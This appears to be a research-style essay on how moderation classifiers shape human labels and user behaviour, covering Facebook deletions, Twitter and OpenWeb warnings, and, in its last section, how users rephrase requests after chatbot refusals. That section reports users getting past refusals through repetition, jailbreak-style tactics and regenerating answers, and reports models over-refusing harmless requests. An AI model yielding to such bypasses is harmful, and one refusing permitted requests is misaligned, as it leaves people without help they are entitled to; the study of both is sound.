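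In a small pilot for *SciPaths* (Jain et al., 2026), annotators identified the earlier work that a scientific paper had needed. Those who used a language model drafted their own answers before consulting it, and assisted pairs of annotators agreed with each other about as much as unassisted pairs did. *SciPaths* also cites earlier research in which requiring people to make an initial decision reduced their over-reliance on AI.

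The main objection to hiding a model's labels is that annotation takes longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about 50% longer to label emotions in short texts when they couldn't see the model's labels. Their agreement fell only slightly, so the researchers went back to showing the labels. But two annotators are too few to rule out a reviewer effect, and Beck and colleagues point out that agreement can overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestion.

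A label that a reviewer gives before seeing the classifier's answer may not stay independent of the classifier. A reviewer who sees the answer after every item learns which labels the classifier usually gives and may start to anticipate them. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), experts who received suggestions agreed with each other slightly more, by about 0.1 on the paper's measure. This difference persisted after the suggestions stopped in one of the two fields but faded in the other.

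### Hiding some suggestions and keeping every judgment

Hiding the suggestion on a random share of items takes less work than asking for two answers every time. A company that labels 4,000 items a month could hide it on 400. If reviewers agree with the classifier on 60% of the hidden items and 80% of the others, they are adopting about half of the suggestions they would otherwise reject. With 400 items, the 60% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, small enough to detect the 20-point gap.

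The company has to choose the 400 items at random. If it hid suggestions only when the classifier was unsure, it would be comparing hard items with easy ones. The classifier would still influence the other 3,600 labels, but the company could use the 400 as a test set. Because the items are new each month, the company can't use them to tell whether standards have changed. That requires blinded relabelling of a fixed set, described later.

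Companies can also store every reviewer's label, not just the majority label, and record whether each reviewer had seen the suggestion. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a growing literature arguing that a single majority label can discard meaningful structure. In the newsletter example, storing every label would distinguish a six-to-four split from a unanimous vote. But if all ten reviewers had seen the suggestion, the company would store an eight-to-two split and couldn't recover the two opinions that the suggestion had changed.

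Thomas and colleagues propose keeping the model's verdict separate from the reviewer's and sending disagreements to more people. They examined 400 disagreements between their model and Google's trained raters. They sided with the model in 49% of the hate speech cases and with the rater in 43%. For violent extremism, the figures were 34% and 50%. The remaining cases lacked context. The researchers weren't policy experts, but their results suggest that independent verdicts can expose mistakes by both the model and the reviewer. However, if a company rechecks only the disagreements, any mistake that the model and reviewer share enters the training data, so the company would also need to recheck some of the agreements.

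## Facebook: what users post after a comment is deleted

Flags and suggested labels change what reviewers do, but a classifier can also change what people write before any reviewer sees it. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) looked for this effect in 412 million public comments that about 1.3 million adult Facebook users in the United States wrote on 1.5 million posts between June and August 2022. Cheng worked at Meta, which owns Facebook.

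A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break Facebook's rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment, so other people saw it only if they changed a setting to show all comments. Above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment, leaving no sign of it for other readers, and sent the user who posted it a warning. If that user had already broken the rules once recently, Facebook also blocked them from posting for a day.

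### A threshold that only changes the odds

Like the Wikipedia study, this one compared cases just above and just below a threshold. But on Facebook, crossing the deletion threshold only made deletion more likely. Facebook might delete a lower-scoring comment because a user had reported it, and other systems exempted some higher-scoring ones. A "fuzzy" regression discontinuity design allows for this:

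effect of a deletion = jump in later behaviour at the threshold ÷ jump in the share of comments deleted there

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the share of comments deleted jumps from 20% to 70% at the threshold, and that users whose comments score just above it go on to have 0.06 fewer comments hidden or deleted than those just below it. The threshold changed the outcome for only half of the comments, so the estimated effect of one deletion is 0.06 ÷ 0.5 = 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted. This calculation assumes that the score affects later behaviour only through deletion. It applies only to comments near the threshold whose deletion depended on the score, and doesn't measure the effect of deleting a comment that Facebook would have deleted anyway.

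As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on what people had posted before the comment, which a deletion couldn't have affected. They found no significant jumps.

### Fewer violations, and for a while fewer comments

The table shows the effect of a deletion on authors with no recent violation, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Days after the deletion | Change in comments and posts | Change in comments hidden or deleted |
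|---|---|---|
| 7 | −4.55 (−6.00 to −3.11) | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) |
| 14 | −5.72 (−9.25 to −2.19) | −0.144 (−0.197 to −0.090) |
| 21 | −3.95 (−9.38 to 1.48) | −0.196 (−0.270 to −0.123) |
| 28 | −1.99 (−10.12 to 6.14) | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) |

Users whose comments scored just below the threshold posted about 13 times in the following week, and Facebook hid or deleted 0.23 of those comments on average. Compared with that baseline, a deletion reduced posting by about a third and later violations, as Facebook counted them, by about half. Violations fell partly because people posted less, but the share of comments hidden or deleted also fell, from roughly 1.8% to 1.3%.

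Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the effect on rule-breaking outlasted the effect on posting. The figures support this, but they are cumulative totals and also suggest that the effect weakened. If a deletion had kept preventing 0.117 violations a week, the total after four weeks would have been about 0.47 instead of 0.19. Most of the benefit seems to have come in the first week, and users didn't cancel it out by breaking the rules more later. They may well have made up for the initial drop in comments, although the 28-day estimate is very uncertain and comes from a smaller sample.

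For repeat offenders, a deletion reduced later hidings and deletions by 0.277 over 28 days. It had no significant effect on how much they posted.

Deletion also affected other people in the same thread. In threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time, a deletion led to about 13 fewer later comments, compared with about 28 in similar threads just below the threshold, and 0.95 fewer hidings and deletions, compared with 1.5. The reduction in hidings and deletions was still 0.88 after excluding everything the deleted comment's author wrote, so nearly all of it came from people who had received no warning. They probably had less to get angry about. Some of this may still be due to the author, since someone who drops an argument after a warning gives others less to reply to. In longer threads, the estimates were too imprecise to show an effect either way.

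Hiding a comment had small and statistically insignificant effects throughout. For authors with no recent violation, the estimate after a week was 0.007 more hidings and deletions, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.026. This interval rules out a reduction even a tenth as large as the one from deletion, at least at the threshold Facebook used for hiding.

### What a warning can teach

A user who receives a warning knows that Facebook has rejected a particular comment and can compare it with their next one. If Facebook silently hides the comment instead, the user may notice only that nobody replied, which also happens to many harmless comments, and so learn nothing about the rule.

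The comparison at the deletion threshold gives this explanation some support. Comments just below the threshold were generally hidden already, so the study measured the effect of deleting a comment rather than only hiding it. Few readers would have seen the comment either way, and the biggest difference for its author was the warning that came with deletion.

It is less clear what users learned from the warning. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (Grüning and Kamin, 2025) reports that Facebook told users about appeals and future consequences, while Reddit users in a similar study also learned why moderators had removed their posts. Facebook users may have behaved better because they understood the rule or because they feared a penalty. Another deletion had an effect of similar size on repeat offenders, who had already had a comment deleted, possibly under a different rule. This suggests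 that penalties matter too. The reason for the change affects the labels, because someone who accepts a rule will follow it everywhere, while someone who only fears a penalty has a reason to look for wording that Facebook won't catch.

The evidence on whether longer explanations help is mixed. Grüning and Kamin describe research on Reddit in which people who received an explanation were less likely to have a later post removed, especially if the explanation was long. But in *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), which covers 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit, longer messages about harmful content were associated with more repeat violations. Neither finding comes from a randomized experiment.

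*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports newer evidence on hiding, from two randomized trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Each trial had 100,000 members, half of whom had offensive content hidden from them. The first reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%, because Nextdoor waited for someone to report a comment before hiding it. In the second, Nextdoor scored content as soon as it appeared, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Hiding didn't reduce how much offensive content members posted in either trial.

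Grüning and Katsaros see this as confirming the Facebook result, and explain both by the lack of any notice to authors. But Nextdoor randomized which users saw the filtered version, so an offensive comment disappeared for readers in the filtered group regardless of which group its author was in. The trials therefore show that seeing less offensive content didn't make people post less of it, which is a different finding from Facebook's. In *Toxic content and user engagement on social media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues found the opposite. They used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from participants for six weeks, and the participants' own posts became less toxic. None of these experiments tested the effect of hiding a comment and telling its author.

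### Counting violations with the system that punishes them

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted a comment as rule-breaking only if Facebook later hid or deleted it. If a warned author posts a threat that Facebook misses, the threat counts as good behaviour. Two very different reactions to a warning can therefore produce the same result.

| | Without deletion | Authors threaten less | Authors disguise threats |
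|---|---|---|---|
| Threats posted | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Hidden or deleted | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Still visible | 20 | 10 | 60 |

The study would report a 50% reduction in both cases. Disguise is common in some places. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), which examines fans of romance games, found that nearly 40% of the toxic passages sampled from the Chinese network Weibo used slang, emoji, sound-alike words or similar variations. This doesn't show that deletions caused the disguise.

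The researchers tested for an unusual concentration of comments just below the thresholds, the usual sign of gaming, and found none. But they tested only the comments they used to compare authors, not the ones those authors wrote after a warning. The paper includes no human labels, user reports or scores from another classifier for these later comments, and it doesn't discuss disguise as an explanation. The researchers worked with de-identified data in aggregate and didn't look at individual records, so they couldn't read what people wrote next.

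The results for short threads are some evidence that conduct really improved, because the other participants received no warning and saw no trace of the deletion, so they had learned nothing about how to avoid one. The users whose comments were deleted may have improved their conduct or may have learned how to avoid deletion.

Deletion counts can also mislead in the other direction, because a drop in deletions can look like an improvement in behavior. Meta loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025 and cut back its automatic enforcement. It removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). Over roughly the same period, Meta's estimates of how common violent content and bullying were on Facebook rose, according to Engadget's *Facebook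 sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

Independent human labels would be the most direct check. Reviewers would read a random sample of later comments by users from both sides of the deletion threshold, without knowing the scores or which users had received a warning. In the example, they would find 50 threats in one case and 100 in the other. Because violations are rare, reviewers would need to label about 13,000 comments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 1.8% versus 1.3%.

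They should also label both groups at the same time. In a 2025 report quoted by The Post Millennial, Meta attributed increases in its estimates for several kinds of violation largely to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Such changes would distort a comparison between two years, but not one between two groups of users whose comments the same reviewers read in the same week. Meta has also begun using AI to help measure how common violations are, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If that AI missed the same disguised threats as the AI that deletes comments, both would wrongly label those threats as acceptable.

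User reports are cheaper, and reports about comments that Facebook left up would be especially informative. If readers report a fixed share of the threats they see, these reports would halve in the example if commenters made fewer threats, and triple if they disguised their threats. But readers may also miss disguised threats, and fewer people may read a less active thread. The first Nextdoor trial used reports to define offensive content, and the second counted them alongside a classifier's scores.

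A second classifier can score every comment, provided that it doesn't miss the same wording as the first. In *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) used Google's toxicity classifier to track users who had posted about 6,000 tweets, nearly all of which contained a slur about disability. He reported a random half of the tweets to Twitter, which removed 3.5% of those and 2.1% of the rest within three weeks. Over that period, hateful tweets made up almost the same share of what the two groups of users posted.

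This experiment is a weak test of what a deletion does, so its result doesn't necessarily contradict the Facebook study. Reporting led to only 14 additional removals per 1,000 tweets. Even if each removal had halved its author's hateful tweets, the average for the whole group would have fallen by just 0.7%, far too little to notice. Twitter also applied some sanctions that the researcher couldn't observe, so the true effect on authors could have been slightly easier to detect.

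The large Reddit study by Zhou and colleagues has the same problem as the Facebook one. It found more compliance after messages from bots than after messages from human moderators. The researchers counted users as compliant if they neither posted much less afterwards nor had an unusually large share of their later posts moderated. Someone who had learned to get round the moderators would also count as compliant. The researchers say it is unclear whether people who keep posting after an explanation are following the rules or circumventing them.

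### What reaches the next training set

If warned authors really do threaten people less, a new random sample of comments will contain fewer clear violations. The remaining ones will probably be closer to the line, because someone who is trying to comply can still misjudge a borderline joke. Suppose an earlier sample contained 100 clear threats and 100 borderline violations, and warnings prevent half of the clear threats but only a tenth of the borderline violations. The borderline share of all violations rises from 50% to 64%. Reviewers will disagree more often, even if their standards stay the same. (Their standards may not stay the same when violations become rare, as later experiments suggest.)

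The Facebook study can't confirm this movement towards the line, because it counted hidden and deleted comments together. A user who went from posting comments that Facebook deletes to posting ones it only hides would show no improvement, while a user who went from just above the hiding threshold to just below it would appear to have stopped breaking the rules. Counting the two separately, or publishing the scores of later comments, would show more of this movement.

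A company that retrains only on recent comments would also have fewer clear threats to learn from. It should keep old threats in the training data, since recent comments come from people who expect deletions and warnings. If the company stopped deleting threats because they had become rare, users might start posting them again, and the retrained classifier might be less able to recognize them.

If users have disguised their threats instead, the effect on the labels depends on who supplies them. A company that labels every undeleted comment as acceptable would, in the example, mislabel 60 threats in its training data, compared with 20 before. The next version of the classifier would learn to allow the disguised wording. If reviewers labelled a random sample of comments and recognized the disguised threats, the classifier would learn to detect them.

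Meta couldn't use these results to predict what would happen if it moved the deletion threshold, because they describe people whose comments scored near the threshold in the summer of 2022. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say that hiding comments might have a stronger effect at a different threshold. A lower deletion threshold would mean warning people who wrote milder comments. Some of them would be easier to persuade, but others would have better reason to think the warning unfair.

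## Twitter and news sites: what people change when warned before posting

The Facebook researchers couldn't read what people wrote after a warning. A site that warns people before publishing their comment has both the draft and whatever they post instead, so it can see what they changed.

Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, tested such a warning on Twitter (now X) in a randomized trial from 26 February to 8 April 2021. All three worked for Twitter at the time. A classifier scored replies in English for threats, harassment and personal attacks. If a reply scored above a threshold, Twitter showed the text to its author before posting it and asked whether they wanted to review it. The author could then edit the reply, delete it or send it unchanged.

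The trial included 219,052 users, and half of them saw these warnings, at most twice a day. Before the trial, the researchers had outside annotators judge 1,929 replies that scored above the threshold, showing them the tweet that each reply answered. A majority considered 95% of the replies toxic.

When a reply triggered a warning, users sent it unchanged 69% of the time, revised it 22% of the time and cancelled it 9% of the time. Over the six weeks, the warned group averaged 5.80 offensive replies per user, compared with 6.20 in the control group, a reduction of 6.4%. The total number of replies didn't change significantly. As on Facebook, the classifier that triggered the warnings also counted the offensive replies, so an insult reworded to get past it would count as an improvement.

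### What people changed on Twitter

The researchers compared the drafts and final versions of 100 randomly chosen revised tweets from the first week. The table gives the label that at least two of the three researchers chose. Its third row combines two of their categories.

| What the author did | Share of revised tweets |
|---|---|
| Removed a swear word or other attack | 37% |
| Left the offensive part essentially as it was | 23% |
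| Kept an offensive word or phrase but made it less recognizable | 27% |
| Replaced one attack with an equally offensive one | 9% |
| Added an attack | 3% |

Only the replies in the first group became less offensive, and they made up about 8% of all replies that triggered a warning. The sample is small, and one researcher put just 28% of the tweets in that group.

A less offensive tweet can still be unacceptable. Outside annotators read 1,113 of the revised tweets without seeing the drafts, and in 34% of cases a majority judged the tweet not toxic. But annotators had judged 5% of replies above the threshold to be not toxic before any editing. If the revised tweets started out like the rest, editing turned about 29% of them from toxic to not toxic. They may have started out milder, since people are probably more willing to edit a slightly rude remark.

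The 27% who kept the offensive wording but made it less recognizable weren't necessarily trying to fool the classifier, since Twitter would have posted their tweets anyway. Some may have meant the edit as a small concession, much as newspapers mask swear words out of consideration for their readers, though the target could still read the insult.

The trial also provides some evidence from people who had seen no warning and so had no reason to disguise anything. These people were outside the trial and replied to tweets that qualified for a warning. The classifier again judged which replies were offensive, and the difference was small: 2.9% when the tweet's author was in the warned group and 3.1% when the author was in the control group.

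### The second warning and the fifth

Users cancelled 11% of replies at the first warning and a smaller share at each later one. They also revised less and sent more replies unchanged. Those who went on to receive five or more warnings reacted to their first much like those who received only one, and each group became less responsive as the warnings continued. This suggests that the decline wasn't simply due to more stubborn people receiving more warnings.

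Katsaros and colleagues attribute part of this decline to the novelty wearing off. They also suggest that users had begun to reconsider before pressing send. If people drop their milder insults without a warning, most of the replies that still trigger one will be those they are determined to send.

The warned group wrote fewer replies that qualified for a warning. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer users wrote a second such reply and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. The paper's discussion gives 20% for five or more, but its counts come to 12.9%. As with Facebook's warnings, these users may have become more civil or learned what the classifier catches.

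A rough calculation suggests that the overall result can be explained without disguised insults. The warned group sent 0.40 fewer offensive replies per user. Cancelled replies account for about 0.17 of that, revisions that annotators considered not toxic for about 0.15, and the smaller number of qualifying drafts for about 0.12. These add up to 0.44, slightly more than the actual reduction. But the 0.40 has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, so some disguised insults may have contributed. The 0.12 may also partly reflect people who had learned to avoid the warning.

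Just over half of the warnings in the trial were the first that a person had received. If a site kept the feature for years, most warnings would probably go to people who had seen one before, and the share who edit would be lower than 22%. The edits the site collected would then come disproportionately from newcomers.

### When the site may reject the comment

OpenWeb runs comment sections for news publishers and sells them a similar warning. Its figures come from its own promotional material, so they are weaker evidence than Twitter's trial. But they cover a case Twitter didn't test, where the site may refuse to publish a comment if the author doesn't change it.

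OpenWeb scored comments with its own software and Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Simon's *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions* describes a test from May to July 2020 with over 50,000 users and 400,000 comments on sites including AOL, Salon and Newsweek. If the system was about to reject a comment or send it to a moderator, it first prompted the commenter to take another look. The commenter could edit the comment once before the usual moderation applied.

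OpenWeb published new figures for January 2021, when it had extended the feature to 41 publishers and warned the people who wrote 1.9 million comments. In *Quality on the Open Web is on the Rise Thanks to “Nudges”*, Lang compares these figures with those from the first test. The table also includes Twitter's results, which are proportions of replies, while OpenWeb's are proportions of users.

| Response to the warning | Twitter, 2021 | OpenWeb, 2020 | OpenWeb, January 2021 |
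|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 22% | 34% | 33% |
| Posted unchanged | 69% | 36% | 30% |
| Gave up | 9% | 12% | 21% |
| Tried posting again, as a reply or after reloading the page | Not reported | 18% | 16% |

OpenWeb's users were more likely to edit, as expected when an unedited comment might be rejected. But the sites, audiences and classifiers also differed, so the threat of rejection may explain only part of the gap.

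The share of people who gave up on posting changed the most between OpenWeb's two sets of figures. Lang takes this as a sign that the warning deters trolls, spammers and people having a bad day. People whose comments were harmless may have left as well, and the percentages don't separate the two groups. These departures would be a composition shift, which readers could easily miss in a report about how many comments improved.

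According to Lang, users on the original sites learned over time and edited more, which seems to contradict the decline on Twitter. Twitter's result is better evidence of how people react to repeated warnings, because its researchers followed the same users from one warning to the next. OpenWeb compared totals from different months, which mix newcomers with people who had seen many warnings, and it had also been rewording its messages to get more people to respond.

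### What OpenWeb's users changed

In the 2020 test, 54% of users who edited their comment made it "immediately permissible", and in January 2021 the figure was 58%. OpenWeb counted a comment as permissible if the system published it or sent it to a moderator instead of rejecting it automatically. Moderators may have rejected some of the comments sent to them, so neither figure shows how many users wrote an edited comment that a person considered acceptable.

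OpenWeb staff also sorted hundreds of edited comments by hand. OpenWeb's *Can machines change human behavior?* (2020) reports that 45% of edits removed or replaced the toxic element and 8% reshaped the whole comment. The Jakarta Post's *Can artificial intelligence encourage good behavior among internet users?* (2020) adds that close to 30% deleted the offending text, while 25.8% kept their content and tried to get it past the system. If all these figures are shares of people who edited, about 15% replaced the toxic element and about 21% did something else, including changing the wrong words or using the edit to complain about the warning.

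The 25.8% is close to the 27% on Twitter who made offensive wording less recognizable. The 25.8% is more likely to reflect deliberate disguise, because those users had a reason to fool the classifier.

The 54% of edits that became permissible are not necessarily the same ones as the 53% that removed, replaced or reshaped something. Someone might delete one insult but overlook another, so the system still rejects the comment, while someone else might disguise an insult and get it accepted. OpenWeb's published figures don't include how many edits of each type the system accepted.

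### Labelling the draft and the edit

Suppose a news site's policy covers only the text of a comment and allows harsh opinions but not insults. Removing an insult then improves the comment rather than gaming the classifier. If the warning was correct, the versions before and after it would usually need these labels.

| Type of edit | Draft | Edited version | What a classifier can learn from the pair |
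|---|---|---|---|
| The author says something different | Unacceptable | Judge it as a new comment | Little about any particular word |
| The author removes the insult and keeps the opinion | Unacceptable | Acceptable, if nothing else breaks the rules | Which words made the draft unacceptable |
| The author keeps the insult but makes it harder to detect | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | That both versions mean the same |
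| The author changes the wrong words | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | That the changed words weren't the problem |

Reviewers still have to read the edited comment, because the type of edit doesn't show whether the new version is acceptable. In one of Simon's examples, a user deleted a crude insult about Barack Obama but still called him a liar, which this site would presumably allow as an opinion. Another user completely rewrote an abusive comment, and the new version told the other person they were headed to hell. OpenWeb classed this as reshaping the comment, but a reviewer might well reject the new version.

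The draft needs a human label too, because the warning may have been a mistake. Twitter's *Tweeting with consideration* (2021) reports that early versions of its classifier often confused sarcasm and friendly banter with offensive language. If the draft was harmless, both versions are acceptable, and an author who seems to have edited the wrong words may have had nothing to correct. To keep reviewers from being influenced by the warning or the other version, the site should hide the warning and give the two versions to different reviewers, along with the comment they answer.

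### When every edit that passes counts as acceptable

Labelling both versions takes time, so a company might instead store an edited comment as acceptable whenever its classifier lets it through. In OpenWeb's proportions, 1,000 edited comments would include 530 whose authors removed, replaced or reshaped something and 258 whose authors disguised what they had written. Suppose the classifier lets through 450 of the first group, all of them really acceptable, 90 of the second, and no others. This split is invented, but its total matches OpenWeb's 54%.

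A sixth of the 540 stored labels are then wrong, all because they mark disguised comments as acceptable. Training on these labels teaches the next classifier to keep accepting the disguises that the current one misses. If more users discover these disguises, all 258 disguised comments could get through. The share of edits that pass would then rise from 54% to 71%, and the company could report that its warning had become more effective even though users were no more civil.

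The rise from 54% to 58% could have a similar cause. It could also reflect better comments, a different set of publishers or a change in the classifier. Lang says that to interpret the results more accurately, OpenWeb would need to assess users' intent by studying their edits and surveying them.

On Twitter, labelling every revised tweet acceptable would have produced even more errors, because annotators judged about two thirds of the revised tweets toxic. The paper doesn't say how many of them scored below the threshold. Giving every revised version its draft's "unacceptable" label would train the classifier to reject posts that people had fixed after a warning.

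If reviewers label them carefully, the pairs are unusually good training data, because the author and the conversation stay the same, and often the opinion does too. When two versions differ in only a few words and reviewers label them differently, those words are probably the reason. Disguised pairs also give staff real examples of content the classifier misses, so they don't have to invent any.

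But only people who edit their comments produce pairs. After a warning, Twitter users sent their reply unchanged or cancelled it 78% of the time, so those replies had no second version. A classifier trained on pairs alone would learn too little from people who ignore warnings. The company should also label a sample of unedited comments and cancelled drafts.

Drafts also raise a privacy problem, since they contain things that people decided not to publish. Twitter therefore didn't show them to outside annotators, so only the three researchers compared the two versions. Public data could help a little. Jigsaw's *Research* describes a record of discussions between Wikipedia contributors that preserves modified and deleted comments, which the contributors had already made public. Reviewers could label both versions of the modified comments to find out how often people tone down a comment on their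 own, and a company could compare this with edits made after a warning.

### The warnings and Perspective by 2026

The Twitter and OpenWeb results are five or six years old and come from particular classifiers and messages of that time. Twitter began showing the warning to English-language users on iPhones and Android phones in 2021. NDTV reported Twitter's claims that, in earlier tests, 34% of users revised or withheld their reply and people wrote 11% fewer offensive replies after one warning. According to X's *About offensive content* in June 2026, the feature still offered the same choice to send, edit or delete a reply and was available only in English.

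Wikipedia has a newer warning, Tone Check, that prompts people to revise promotional language before they publish an edit. The Wikimedia Foundation planned to test it without limiting how many warnings someone could see in one session, to learn whether a limit was necessary. According to the foundation's announcement plan, it planned to turn the feature on by default after the test for newcomers on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias. The foundation's task list marks the default setting as complete for its partner Wikipedias and still open for the rest.

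Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 because, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw won't help users move to a replacement.

Perspective's scores for the same text could change even while the service was running. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, criticize Jigsaw for retraining the model without letting users choose a version or see a list of changes. They cite a study that used a later version to rescore a standard set of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. A site that scored drafts in one year and the edited versions in another could mistake a change in the model for better behaviour.

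Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still study the model after it shuts down. Companies can't use those scores to check their own collections of drafts and edits. From January 2027 they also won't be able to rerun the model that triggered the warnings, so any company that stored only whether each version passed will need people to read the comments again.

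## Rephrased requests after a chatbot refuses: clarification or disguise

Rephrased chatbot requests can be harder to judge than revised news comments. A reviewer who compares a comment with its draft can usually see whether the insult is gone, but a chatbot's policy often depends on why the user wants the answer, and rewording the request may leave that as unclear as before. An honest user and a dishonest one can even send the same second message after the same refusal.

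### Four kinds of second attempt

Suppose a chatbot has refused to tell the newsletter writer how people set up accounts that imitate celebrities. If she replies that she writes about online fraud and wants to warn her readers, that is a clarification, because the information is true and the policy permits her aim. She could also narrow the request to something the policy clearly allows, such as how readers can recognize a fake account. Or she could repeat the original request, word for word or in new words that add nothing relevant.

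A fraudster who is refused help posing as a singer can also narrow his request or repeat it in disguise. If he gives up deceiving anyone and asks how to label a parody account, he has narrowed the request, and the chatbot should answer it. He has disguised it if he still means to pose as the singer and rewords the request to hide this.

Reviewers can often recognize a repeated or narrower request by comparing it with the refused one, but they can't distinguish clarification from disguise this way, because that depends on whether the user is telling the truth.

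A detailed explanation isn't suspicious in itself either. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2025), in *Show or Tell?*, analysed 211,414 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to make public. Among people who had used the service for more than two weeks, bare requests were much less common at the twentieth request than at the first, and requests with background information were more common. Opening requests don't show what people add after a refusal, but a classifier that treated extra context as a warning sign would penalise experienced users most.

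A successful second attempt also doesn't prove that the user explained or hid anything. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, gave 20 language models 115 ambiguous requests, each in five wordings with the same meaning. On average, a model answered all five wordings safely for 53% of the requests and all five unsafely for 21%. For another 25%, it answered some wordings safely and others unsafely. A user who innocently changes a few words can therefore get a very different answer by luck.

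### After real refusals

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied public logs of conversations with 15 models. Because chatbots choose their words partly at random, the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev used such cases to estimate whether refusals discourage people from continuing. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group that he could measure precisely, a refusal made a further message 3 to 17 percentage points less likely.

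People whose opening message to GPT-3.5-turbo had a raised score on OpenAI's moderation classifier behaved differently from the other groups. After a refusal, 78% of their non-empty messages repeated the refused request or escalated it. Kireyev found jailbreak-style tactics, meaning attempts to get a model to break its rules, in 17.3% of those messages, compared with 4.6% of messages after an answer. Of all the group's messages after a refusal, 41% were empty, compared with at most 5.5% in the other groups. An empty message made the model generate a new response, which often contained what it had just refused to provide.

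The 17.3% figure could overstate or understate the share of disguises. It could be too high because an honest person whose question was wrongly refused may try a trick they saw online, and too low because a good disguise wouldn't look like a jailbreak. Kireyev doesn't decide whether the most persistent users were determined to get an answer or deliberately testing the model, and he warns that people in these logs tend to be enthusiasts and testers. The logs don't record users' aims, but they do show that plain repetition is common, at least in one such group.

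In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026) raise another problem with WildChat. Its users may behave differently because they know researchers will see their conversations. They instead collected ChatGPT histories that 300 people had built up in ordinary use and later donated. Donated histories could be a better source on refusals too, since researchers could ask the donors what they had wanted.

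*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports interviews about chatbot refusals in conversations about mental health. People described feeling insulted or watched when a chatbot wrongly treated them as a risk. One had been discussing how alcohol affects people as they age, and the chatbot treated this as a request for medical advice. Several wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing.

### Simulated users with harmless aims

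*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of unknown aims by fixing each user's aim in advance. Its benchmark, CarryOnBench, starts from 398 requests that look harmful. Each is paired with a harmless aim, based on contexts from an earlier dataset that human annotators had checked. One request, very like the newsletter writer's, asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, and the person asking is taking a course in social media marketing.

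Zheng and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to play the user. They tested 14 chatbot models on 5,970 conversations, 15 for each request, with two to six user messages per conversation. After the opening request, the simulated user followed a set sequence of moves, and Gemini only worded the messages. Human judges found 82% of these messages natural.

To measure how useful the answers were, the researchers also compiled a checklist for each request, with 18 items on average, of information that would serve the harmless aim without enabling the harmful one. Another model checked which items each answer contained. Its judgments matched those of two of the researchers on 72% and 79% of items, and those two researchers agreed with each other on 78%.

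The table lists the seven kinds of follow-up. Its last column compares the share of the checklist found in the chatbot's next answer with that model's average.

| Follow-up | What the simulated user does | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Explains the harmless purpose without asking again | +16.4 |
| Re-asking | Asks again and includes the purpose | +14.9 |
| Context switching | Asks a related question that serves the same purpose | +8.6 |
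| Pushback | Objects to the response without adding information | −7.1 for pushback and rephrasing as a group |
| Rephrasing | Asks for the same thing in other words | (as above) |
| Delaying | Says something like "let me think" | −14.9 |
| Acknowledging | Says something like "I see" | −16.1 |

Zheng and colleagues infer from the last two rows that models treat a user who pauses as more suspicious than one who objects. A more ordinary explanation is that "I see" doesn't ask for anything, so the reply doesn't need to contain much information.

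Ten of the 15 conversations for each request included at least one clarification, meaning any of the first three moves. The other five contained only the remaining moves. For a further comparison, the researchers put the request and the harmless aim in a single opening message. The figures below are the percentages of the checklist that seven of the 14 models covered.

| Model | First answer, no purpose given | Purpose given at once | Whole conversation with clarification | Whole conversation without |
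|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5 | 25.2 | 52.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.2 | 35.7 | 37.0 | 17.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 45.9 | 49.9 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 70.7 | 75.2 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 63.2 | 65.4 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.6 | 72.1 | 74.8 | 48.6 |

Across all 14 models, first answers covered 10.5–37.6% of the checklist, while answers to people who stated their purpose at the start covered about 25–72%. So the models could provide much of the missing information but left it out of their first answers. Coverage reached 37–75% in conversations with clarification and 15–50% in those without it.

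Thirteen of the 14 models did better in a conversation with clarification than when the opening message stated the purpose. Zheng and colleagues suggest that building up context over a conversation works better than stating the purpose at once. But each conversation had two to six answers, and an item counted if it appeared in any of them, while the single message got only one answer. The extra answers alone might explain the small gains of most models, but not the gap between conversations with and without clarification, because those were equally long.

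### More help and more harmful answers

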